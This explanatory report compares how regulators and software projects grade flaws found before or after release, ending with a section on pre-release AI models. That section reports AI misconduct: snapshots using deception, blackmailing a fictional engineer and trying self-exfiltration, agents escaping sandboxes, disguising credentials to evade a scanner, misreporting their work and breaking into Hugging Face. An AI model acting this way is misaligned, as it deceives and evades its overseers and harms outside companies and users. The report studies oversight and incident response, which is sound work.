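| B | Possible but not likely | Likely | Very likely |
| C | | Possible but not likely | Possible |

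A hazard needs to meet only one description in its row. Class A calls for the most attention and for immediate action by the company. The classes have no numerical thresholds, so staff have to decide whether a 1 in 500 chance of death makes model A's hazard "likely" or "possible". Model B would presumably be in Class B, because one owner's death is possible but very unlikely.

The number of products may still affect the class indirectly. PPAI, a trade association for companies that make promotional goods, says that staff judge likelihood partly by how many injuries have occurred or could occur. Ten million kettles could cause more injuries than 100 kettles, so an assessor who counts possible injuries might put model B in a higher class than an assessor who considers a single kettle.

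### Goods that have not left the factory

If a company catches a fault before it ships anything, the number of products distributed is zero. The duty to report also depends on distribution. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a company to report a product "which it has distributed in commerce" if the product breaks a safety standard. A kettle maker that finds dangerous insulation before shipping any kettles would normally have nothing to report and no hazard class.

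In the Consumer Product Safety Act, distribution in commerce includes delivering goods into commerce and holding them for sale afterwards, so it does not require a sale to a consumer. If a shop is holding 10,000 dangerous kettles for sale, they count towards the hazard even if nobody has been exposed to them. The factor therefore measures how far the product has got in distribution.

If a company finds a defect after shipping part of a production run, CPSC's *Recall Checklist* tells it to stop production, isolate its stock, ask distributors to stop selling and contact anyone expecting a shipment. The company can repair the isolated products, but it should mark them or their packaging so people can tell them from the defective ones. These steps keep the number of people exposed from rising, whatever hazard class the CPSC staff choose.

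The Commission also considers the number of defective products distributed when it sets a civil penalty for a knowing violation. Other factors include the severity of the risk and whether anybody was injured (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). An absence of injuries can therefore reduce what a company pays, even though it carries little weight with NHTSA. The two positions are compatible because a penalty is for what the company has already done, while a recall protects people from harm that could still happen.

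### Europe's Safety Gate: one consumer at a time

Safety Gate is the European Union's system for sharing alerts about dangerous products other than food and medicines. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for it, Implementing Decision 2019/417, grade a product by the risk to a consumer over the product's foreseeable lifetime. The assessor imagines how an injury could happen, splits the story into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For model A, the steps might be:

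chance that the insulation fails = 1 in 50

chance that the owner then touches live metal = 1 in 2

chance that the shock kills = 1 in 5

overall chance = 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1 in 500

The guidelines have four levels of injury. Level 1 needs only first aid, level 2 may need a visit to an emergency department, level 3 normally means a stay in hospital, and level 4 is or could be fatal. The assessor looks up the injury level and the probability in a table.

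| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
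| Over 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Here "Serious" is worse than "High". Model A is rated Serious and model B Low, although model B is expected to kill 25 times as many people, because the table doesn't account for the number of users. An authority that wanted to act against model B would have to justify it separately, for example by pointing out that five deaths are expected and a repair is cheap.

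The table describes one consumer and one product, so the grade is the same before and after the first sale. Customs officers sometimes stop dangerous goods at the border, and Safety Gate carries alerts about these shipments, so a kettle can be listed as a Serious risk even if no European consumer has ever owned one. The alert is still useful because the importer may try another port, or another company may already be selling the same kettle in a different country.

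### The FAA calculates both

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have to choose between the two measures. When somebody reports a safety problem with a large aircraft in service, its engineers can use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the agency set out in a 2011 handbook. In simplified form, the two main calculations are:

fleet risk = number of aircraft × remaining flight hours per aircraft × chance of the failure per flight hour × chance that the failure causes a fatal accident

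individual risk = chance of the failure per flight hour × chance that the failure causes a fatal accident × share of the people on board who die

Fleet risk is the expected number of accidents, which analysts can also weight by the number of deaths. Individual risk is the chance that a person on board dies during one hour of flight. Multiplying it by a flight's length in hours gives the risk for that flight.

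A problem can be acceptable by fleet risk and unacceptable by individual risk, or the reverse. If only five aircraft of a type remain, a dangerous fault may produce a small fleet risk, but the people on board still face a high individual risk. If a type has thousands of aircraft, a fault that poses very little risk to any one passenger can still be expected to cause a crash eventually.

### The 737 MAX estimate

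On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on how to respond. Other 737 MAXs kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The FAA's engineers also applied TARAM. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a fleet life of as long as 45 years, and estimated that, without a correction, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over that life. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public at a hearing in December 2019.

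Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320 aircraft, or one crash every three years once spread over 45 years. The estimate sounds very different for a single flight. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year (an assumption for this calculation) and a crash kills everyone on board, then:

individual risk = 15 ÷ (4,800 × 45 × 3,000) = about 2.3E-8 per flight hour

A passenger on a two-hour flight would have about a 1 in 22 million chance of dying because of the fault. The fleet figure is a strong reason to change the software, while the passenger's figure makes it easier to believe that the change can wait a few months.

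Airlines had only about 350 of the aircraft at the end of 2018. At the estimated rate, a fleet of that size would have one crash from this cause in about 40 years. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019, four months after the FAA's order. The estimate implied a less than 1% chance of another crash that soon. The FAA had probably underestimated how often the sensor would fail or how often pilots would then lose control. Extreme bad luck is possible but much less likely. Fleet risk and individual risk both depend on those two estimates, so calculating both did not protect against the error.

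### What happens when no aircraft are in service

If there are no aircraft, fleet risk is zero, but individual risk doesn't change because its formula doesn't include the number of aircraft. "The fleet" can mean only the aircraft that already exist, or it can include those expected later. For its MAX estimate, the FAA counted 4,800 aircraft when airlines had about 350, so over nine-tenths of them did not yet exist.

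Suppose the FAA had discovered the MCAS fault just before Boeing delivered the first 737 MAX in 2017 and had made the same estimates.

| Aircraft counted | Number | Fleet risk | Individual risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service before the first delivery | 0 | 0 crashes | 2.3E-8 |
| In service at the end of 2018 | 350 | 0.024 crashes a year | 2.3E-8 |
| Whole planned fleet | 4,800 | 15 crashes | 2.3E-8 |

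In 2017, an assessor who counted only aircraft in service would have seen no cause for concern, while one who counted the planned fleet would have reached the same estimate of 15 crashes that the FAA's engineers reached in 2018. Counting the planned fleet is more useful for a defect found before release, but the result depends on a sales forecast. If Boeing had expected to sell 480 aircraft, the estimate would have been 1.5 crashes with the same software.

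The grounding of the MAX is a real case of a fleet with no aircraft in service. US airlines stopped flying it on 13 March 2019, and their fleet risk fell to zero while it was grounded. The FAA let it return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. During those 20 months, the useful figure was the risk to passengers on the first flight back.

### Whether to act, how fast and how widely

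These regulators disagree less than their formulas suggest, because they use the results for different decisions.

| Measure | Does the number exposed count? | Before any unit is released | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's inconsequentiality test | No | No exemption; the maker must correct the fault before sale | Whether the company must run a recall |
| CPSC's hazard factors | Yes, but a high number isn't essential | The number distributed is zero | Whether the company must act |
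| CPSC's hazard classes | Perhaps indirectly | Normally no class | How fast and how widely to act |
| Safety Gate's risk level | No | Same as after release | Whether to alert other countries quickly |
| FAA's fleet risk | Yes | Zero, or the full figure for the planned fleet | Whether to order a correction, and how soon |
| FAA's individual risk | No | Same as after release | Whether people can keep flying in the meantime |

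NHTSA also counts vehicles once it has decided that a recall is necessary. Takata airbag inflators could explode and throw metal at the people in the car. NHTSA's *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (2020), which denied the company an exemption for its vehicles, describes a programme that coordinated the repairs. So many vehicles were affected that the programme had to make sure the most dangerous ones got parts first. The number of vehicles therefore affected how long an owner waited for a repair, but not whether the owner deserved one. The programme ranked vehicles mainly by age and region, with a separate category for humid areas such as the Gulf Coast.

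Before release, no owners are waiting for repairs, and a company can usually hold back the whole product while it fixes the defect. The number of people exposed is then zero for every defect, so it can't be used to rank them. Model A and model B still differ in individual risk. An assessor who also wants to know how much harm the discovery prevented can multiply that risk by planned sales, but should record the result separately, because the company can change its sales plan without changing the defect.

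## Software flaws: severity recorded apart from release status

Google builds its Chrome browser from an open-source project called Chromium. For each reported security flaw, Chromium's engineers record how much damage an attacker could do with it and, in a separate field, which versions of the browser contain it. A flaw therefore gets a severity rating even if it is in code that no user can run, whereas the FDA and the CPSC normally assign no severity class to a product that has never left the factory.

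### How Chromium rates severity

Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* define four levels.

| Severity | What an attacker could do | Target for getting the fix to all Chrome users |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (S0) | Read or write anything on the computer that the user could | Under 30 days |
| High (S1) | Run code as if it came from another website, or read another website's data | Under 60 days |
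| Medium (S2) | Read or change limited information, or do harm only in combination with other bugs | No stated target |
| Low (S3) | Very little, because the bug has a narrow scope or is extremely hard to use | No stated target |

Engineers lower the severity when something makes an attack harder. Under Chromium's current guidelines, a bug normally drops one level if the user must do something unusual to trigger it. A flaw that would otherwise be Critical is High if the attacker must first take over the renderer, the part of the browser that displays web pages.

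The severity also drops one level if a test shows that MiraclePtr protects against the bug. MiraclePtr guards against use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It is a safeguard in the running browser, like the interlocks that count under MIL-STD-882E's software guidance.

Chromium's severity rating therefore partly reflects how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how many users are affected. A Critical flaw stays Critical even if it affects only people who run Chrome on Linux. NHTSA took the same view when it refused to excuse Continental on the grounds that it had sold only three of the tyres.

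### How Chromium records where a bug is

According to Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, engineers enter the number of the oldest affected version in a field called Found In. An automated tool then puts the bug on one of four lists:

- Extended, for an older version that still gets security fixes
- Stable, for the version that most people use
- Beta, for the next version, which volunteers are testing
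- Head, for the newest development code

A fifth list, None, is for bugs that cannot affect anyone who runs Chrome with its default settings, usually because the flawed code is missing from the finished product or is behind a switch that is off by default. Only a person can put a bug on this list.

Chromium interprets this narrowly. A feature that is on for just 1% of users does not qualify. A feature that is on by default but that Google has temporarily turned off does not qualify either, because some devices cannot reach the service that turns it off. Engineers must also consider whether an attacker could turn the feature on. If the check runs in a part of the browser that the attacker already controls, the attacker can change the result.

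Engineers still rate the severity of a bug on the None list "as if the feature were enabled or the code reachable". The NRC similarly graded the wiring at Vogtle as if nobody would correct it.

Chromium did not always record severity apart from release status. Under an older edition of its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, a bug could drop one or more levels because it needed a non-default feature. A dangerous bug in an unfinished feature might then be recorded as Medium, and the rating would be too low once the feature was switched on. Engineers now use the labels Type=Vulnerability and P1 in place of older ones such as Type-Bug-Security and Pri-1, which appear in Chromium's older guide, *Security Labels And Components*.

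The current system also has a weakness, because the automated tool never changes the None list. If a team turns on a feature that contains a known bug on that list, somebody has to remember to move the bug to another one. Until then, the tool will not block a release because of it.

### One memory bug in four places

Chromium's documentation follows a hypothetical bug from report to publication. An outside researcher reports that version 123, then in development, can corrupt its own memory. The engineer on duty confirms a buffer overflow in the renderer, meaning the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Every version back to 120, the Extended release, has the bug. The engineer rates its severity High and gives it priority P1, the second most urgent level.

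A developer fixes the bug within days. A release manager approves the fix for version 121, the stable release, and it goes out in the next weekly update. The researcher receives $7,000, and the bug gets a CVE identifier, a public reference number for a vulnerability. Fourteen weeks after the fix, the tool makes the bug report public.

Suppose instead that a recent change had introduced the bug and it had not spread as far. The table applies Chromium's rules to four cases.

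| | Switched off | Development | Beta | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | High | High | High |
| Priority | P1 | P1 | P1 | P1 |
| List | None | Head | Beta | Stable |
| Effect on releases | None | Holds up the stable release | Holds up the stable release | Too late to hold it up |
| Deadline for the fix | None stated | Before the version becomes stable | Before the version becomes stable | With all users in under 60 days |
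| Other versions that get the fix | None | None | Beta | Beta and stable |
| Reward for an outside researcher | Possible if Google is likely to turn the code on | Considered | Considered | Considered |
| CVE identifier | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Yes |
| Report opened to the public | 14 weeks after closing | 14 weeks after closing | 14 weeks after closing | 14 weeks after closing |

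The "probably none" entries are an inference. Chromium assigns the identifier while preparing a stable update, so it would have no obvious reason to assign one to a bug fixed earlier.

If the bug were Critical, it would also hold up the beta release. If attackers were already using it, its priority would rise to P0 and the target for a fix would be seven days or less, but its severity would remain High.

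Once a developer has fixed a bug, Chromium gives outside companies that build products on its code access to the bug report, whichever list the bug is on. The public can eventually read about the bug too, even if it never reached them. A medical device maker that quietly recovers its own stock leaves no such public record.

A bug's release status shows how far it had got when somebody found it, but not how far it would have got otherwise. A bug that the next morning's test was certain to catch goes on the same Beta list as one that every remaining test would have missed. Neither the release status nor the severity field describes how the developers came to make the mistake. Chromium partly addresses this by asking whoever fixes a bug to look for similar ones and to file a new report even on a slight suspicion.

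### Firefox bugs that exist only in Nightly

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also rates severity separately from release status. Its developers mark each supported version as affected or unaffected. The newest code goes into Nightly, a test version that anyone can download.

Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can show attackers where the hole is before most users have the update. Under Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, developers therefore need permission before they add certain fixes to the code. The rule now covers mainly bugs that let a malicious web page break into the browser's main process. Developers can skip this step, however serious the bug, if three things are true:

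1. They have identified the change that introduced the bug.
2. They have marked Beta and the long-term support version as unaffected.
3. Mozilla has shipped the bug only in Nightly.

Mozilla also delays publishing tests that would reveal too much to an attacker about how to trigger a security bug. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* sets the delay at four weeks after the fixed version comes out. Tests for a bug found only in development versions can be published once developers have fixed it in all of them, because the bug "was never released to the world".

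Mozilla's exemption for Nightly is reasonable because Nightly has few users compared with the stable version, and they get new builds quickly, so an attacker has little time to use what the fix reveals. However, a Nightly build counts as released by the standard that MDSAP applies to medical devices, because it is outside the maker's control.

An earlier version of Mozilla's approval rules also included the exemption, but the rest of the rules were stricter and required developers to get approval for most bugs rated High. Mozilla relaxed them because AI tools can now examine a fix and work out the flaw behind it, so shipping a fix quickly gives more protection than disguising it.

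### Why an unreleased product gets no CVE identifier

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives vulnerabilities public reference numbers so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. It authorises software companies, researchers, national security teams and others to assign the numbers. The program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. Under rule 4.2.10, numbering authorities "SHOULD NOT" assign numbers to flaws in products that "are not and were never publicly available".

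In these rules "SHOULD NOT" is a recommendation, not a prohibition like "MUST NOT", so an authority with a good reason could assign an identifier to a flaw in an unreleased product. Somebody would then have to disclose the flaw publicly. The recommendation covers only products that were "never" available, so flaws in a product withdrawn from sale can still get identifiers.

The rule refers to products, not versions, so the status of a Nightly bug is unclear. Both Firefox and Nightly are publicly available. Some authorities are stricter. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, which cover software related to the Erlang programming language, require a flaw to be in publicly released software and "not just in development branches". In an older case, a CVE number was withdrawn because the problem was not a security issue in a "generally available" product, according to the notice reproduced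 in Vulners' *CVE-2016-7293*.

A CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause if known, and link to a public source. It should also identify the versions that contain a fix. One record listed by the Linux distribution NixOS concerns password handling in Chrome before version 147.0.7727.101. An attacker who had taken over the renderer could use the flaw to leak data from other websites. The record includes Chromium's severity rating, High.

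Without an identifier, a pre-release flaw has no such record. The main loss is the flaw's cause, since other developers might be making the same mistake. The list of affected versions isn't needed, because nobody outside the company has a copy to update. Outsiders also lose a way to judge how well a company's checks work. Suppose company A catches 90 flaws before release and company B catches 10, and each releases software with ten more flaws that later get identifiers. A's checks stopped 90% of its flaws and B's stopped 50%, but the CVE list shows ten for each.

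Flaws in shared code are an exception. If a company that assigns identifiers finds a flaw in a library from a supplier who also assigns them, it must notify the supplier and let the supplier assign the identifier first. This should work even when the company's product is unreleased, because the library is already public. Other users of the library can then learn of the flaw.

### The metric groups in CVSS version 4.0

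Many organisations score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US non-profit FIRST. FIRST's specification for version 4.0, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), sorts the values that determine the score into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | The product's maker |
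| Threat | Whether exploit code or reports of attacks exist | The organisation using the product |
| Environmental | Protections around a particular system, and how much its owner depends on it | The organisation using the product |

A fourth group, supplemental, adds information such as how easily an organisation could recover, but does not change the score.

The base values assume a reasonable worst case. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, the assessor scores the system in that configuration, much as Chromium's engineers treat a disabled feature as enabled. How somebody found the flaw does not affect the score. Blank threat and environmental values also default to the worst case, so a score based only on the base values assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. FIRST asks people to label such a score CVSS-B. The label becomes CVSS-BT with a threat value added,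 CVSS-BE with environmental values, and CVSS-BTE with both.

To design the scale, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of values into 270 sets and asked experts to compare their severity. A table gives the score for the worst combination in each set, and the others in the set may score slightly less, depending on how many steps they are from it.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device from anywhere on the internet, without a password or help from a user. The base score is 9.3, and the base values stay the same in every row below.

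| Environmental change | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| A firewall limits attacks to the neighbouring network | 8.7 | High |
| People can reach the device only from its own console | 8.6 | High |
| A firewall, plus a system that blocks known attacks | 7.7 | High |
| The same protections, and the device runs only some of the time | 7.7 | High |

The firewall moves the flaw into a less severe set, where it is one of the worst combinations, so it gets the set's full score of 8.7. Restricting access to the console keeps the flaw in the same set but one step below the worst, which lowers the score by only 0.1. Blocking known attacks makes an attack more complex and moves the flaw into another set. The limited running time in the last row adds another obstacle, but the score does not change. FIRST scores this obstacle together with attack complexity on a two-level scale,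 and the higher complexity had already put the flaw on the less severe level.

### When teams read the base score as risk

Product makers and public databases typically publish only the CVSS base score, and many security teams use it to decide what to fix first. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". CyberDefenders argues in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a guide for security analysts, that most teams misuse CVSS by treating a severe flaw as an urgent one. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, reported that only the base group had been used in practice until then, partly because working out the optional values takes time and resources.

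This can put repairs in the wrong order. Suppose a team has the 9.3 flaw on a device with both protections, and another flaw with a base score of 8.7 on a device with neither. The 9.3 flaw comes first by base score, but it drops to 7.7 once the environmental values are filled in and should come second.

The threat value matters for many more flaws. FIRST estimates that 3% to 5% of vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers have known exploits. If a team leaves the threat value blank for 1,000 such vulnerabilities, CVSS treats them all as under attack, including roughly 950 to 970 with no known exploit.

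FIRST agrees that the base score is not enough. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says in a section heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST says users should add information about attackers and a system's surroundings by filling in the threat and environmental groups. It suggests automating much of this work, for example by updating every device behind the same firewall at once.

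This is a good answer to the complaint that CVSS ignores context, but it does not address Rapid7's point about cost. A small team with thousands of flaws and poor records of its own equipment may never adjust the base score. The defaults err on the side of safety, since leaving a value blank makes a flaw look worse than it is.

CVSS's threat and environmental groups also work less well before release. The environmental group covers how easily attackers can reach a particular system, but before a product has users, the only systems running it are the developer's own. FIRST leaves the number of affected customers out of CVSS. A developer could set the threat value to "Unreported", which means that nobody knows of any attacks or public exploit code. That would lower the score, but only because outsiders have never had the product, and attacks or exploit code could appear on the day of release.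 CVSS has no value for "not yet released", so a developer who uses it to score a pre-release flaw needs a separate field for release status, like Chromium's.

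## AI models whose flaws were found before release

An AI model goes through more stages before release than a browser does, and it can affect people at most of them. During training, the developer of a large language model saves copies of its weights, the numbers that make up most of the model. These copies, called snapshots, can behave quite differently from one another. The developer tests some of them, may hire outsiders to test them too, and may let its staff use a model before releasing one to the public. Many models now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and use websites, so a flaw can do more damage than a wrong answer on a screen.

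The four cases below involve flaws found in models that had not been released to the public. In at least two of them, the model had already affected people outside the company.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside testing group, to check an early snapshot of the model for anything its own safety assessment had missed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. It sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions.

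Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot deceived so often when deception would help it reach a goal that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally". By including internal deployment, Apollo counted Anthropic's own staff among the people the model could expose to harm.

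Anthropic largely agreed, having seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used an ordinary prompt. Some details also looked artificial, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. Anthropic still called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

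Anthropic then changed the training several times and judged that it had largely solved the obedience problem. One change restored a relevant dataset that the company had accidentally left out. That omission is a finding about Anthropic's process, like the missing quality checks at Vogtle, and it would deserve attention even if every later snapshot had behaved perfectly.

Apollo's testers used fictional scenarios, so they probably put nobody outside the tests in danger. But Anthropic also reviewed pilot use of its snapshots inside and outside the company, so some version of Opus 4 had real users before the launch.

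### A repair without a retest

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied instead on an automated audit that included similar scenarios and concluded that the released version behaved roughly like other models already in use.

Retraining a model changes its weights, so a test of the old snapshot is only indirect evidence about the retrained model, whether the result was good or bad. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version.

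*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that when an audit turns up many obvious faults, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones, and people may blame a known fault for behaviour that has another cause. The post's author still thought the release very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic answered this sort of worry by saying that dozens of hours of human review had found only blatant attempts at self-preservation, and that if the model were making many subtle attempts, reviewers should have noticed a few of the clumsier ones. This is reasonable, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have been a more direct check.

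Anthropic treated early snapshots of a model differently when assessing dangerous abilities than when assessing deceptive behaviour. It gave its decision-makers the ability scores of every snapshot, so an ability that appeared only in a discarded snapshot could still count against the released model. But it treated deceptive behaviour in a discarded snapshot as something that training had since removed. This difference makes sense if retraining changes a model's habits more easily than its abilities.

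Anthropic assigned the released Opus 4 a formal level, AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It described the deception only in words and gave it no formal level.

Anthropic also released Opus 4 with some known flaws. In one test, the model learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values. It would also generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's control if it believed the attempt was already under way. Anthropic had added training against this very late, so the behaviour was "still largely present". The company relied on its security to stop any real attempt, and on evidence that models rarely start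 one.

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the model's blackmail alongside Apollo's advice against release. Readers could easily have missed that Apollo's advice concerned a version that was never released, while the blackmail occurred in the version that was.

### A model that OpenAI's staff were already using

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff using it under monitoring saw behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in its usual tests.

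In one internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement on a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website for code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the result on GitHub.

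OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating. This leak was harmless and even useful, but a leak of confidential material would have been just as hard to take back.

In another task, the model tried to get private answers that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised the credential it was using and openly stated that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

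OpenAI paused staff access because of incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on them, trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed "low-severity". The replays were not exact, since the model does not do the same thing every time.

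OpenAI gave three examples of what it meant by low severity:

- The model started a second coding session with a permissive setting that it did not need.
- It logged in to other machines assigned to the person it was working for, without a good reason, and tried but failed to log in to machines belonging to other employees.
- It issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

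It isn't clear whether OpenAI graded what happened or what could have happened. This may matter little for the command that timed out, because it would have affected only one machine. It matters more for the failed logins, which would presumably have got a higher grade if they had worked. The post has no severity label for either of the two incidents described earlier.

OpenAI later restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It argues that no set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers also need a period of limited, monitored use before they expand access. The case supports this, since staff use revealed faults that the tests had missed. But the GitHub post came from an evaluation, so the testing had affected outsiders too.

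### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of its next flagship. The company's tests had found that the model misrepresented its actions more than its predecessor did and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

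The model was less likely than earlier ones to slack off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

This is a pass-or-fail grade for one use. Jain said the bar is especially high for models that OpenAI releases to users, so a model that fails it could presumably still be acceptable for research. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called the decision a cancellation, while Mint called it a pause. Both are partly right, because OpenAI called off the October release but, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, would keep the base model and train it further.

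OpenAI did release a smaller model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. GPT-6.1 Astra lacked these qualities, so a finding about one model in a family is weak evidence about the others.

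On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that stops a model from finishing its work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. But the new models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

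That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may be much rarer or less harmful, but Rai and Mint give no failure rates for the shelved model, so readers cannot compare the two. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI's threshold for release lies somewhere between the two models, but not exactly where.

### Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in July 2026, agents running on them escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI never planned to release one of the models and was already selling the other.

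The unreleased model caused most of the damage. OpenAI describes it in its technical report on the incident as an internal research model that only a small number of staff used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running with fewer safeguards than it has for paying customers.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on four other online services, two of which they only read. The agents harmed other companies and their users, who had not agreed to take part in a test, but did not affect OpenAI's customers or their data.

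The test was also more dangerous than ordinary use of the same models. OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and the monitors it used for staff coding did not cover these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get.

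A hundredfold reduction in risk per session doesn't necessarily make release safer overall than testing. If a company runs 1,000 test sessions and customers later run a million similar ones, each 100 times safer, the customers' sessions would still produce ten times as many expected incidents. But each test session is more dangerous, and the people at risk from it may not know it is taking place.

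### From "not required" to "warning shot"

OpenAI changed its assessment as the consequences changed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages without permission and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

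OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day, calling the incident "unprecedented". By late August it was calling it a "warning shot". The agents were doing more by July than in May, so some of the change was justified. But unauthorised contact between agents and unauthorised internet access were visible weeks before any outsider reported harm, and staff who judged these behaviours by their results so far had little reason to stop the test.

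OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of the signs. It has since promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how severe each is. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot despite controls meant to keep it offline. Mint reported that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is far better than in June, but slow if the alert was among the most severe.

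Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked part of this account by examining transcripts of the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the warnings in May and June were outside their remit. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI redacted information it considered important and that confirming OpenAI's own report was not part of the job. Most of the evidence on how soon somebody could have graded the problem correctly therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed the problem.

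### The stages between training and release

The cases suggest a ladder of nine stages. A model need not pass through all of them or take them in order.

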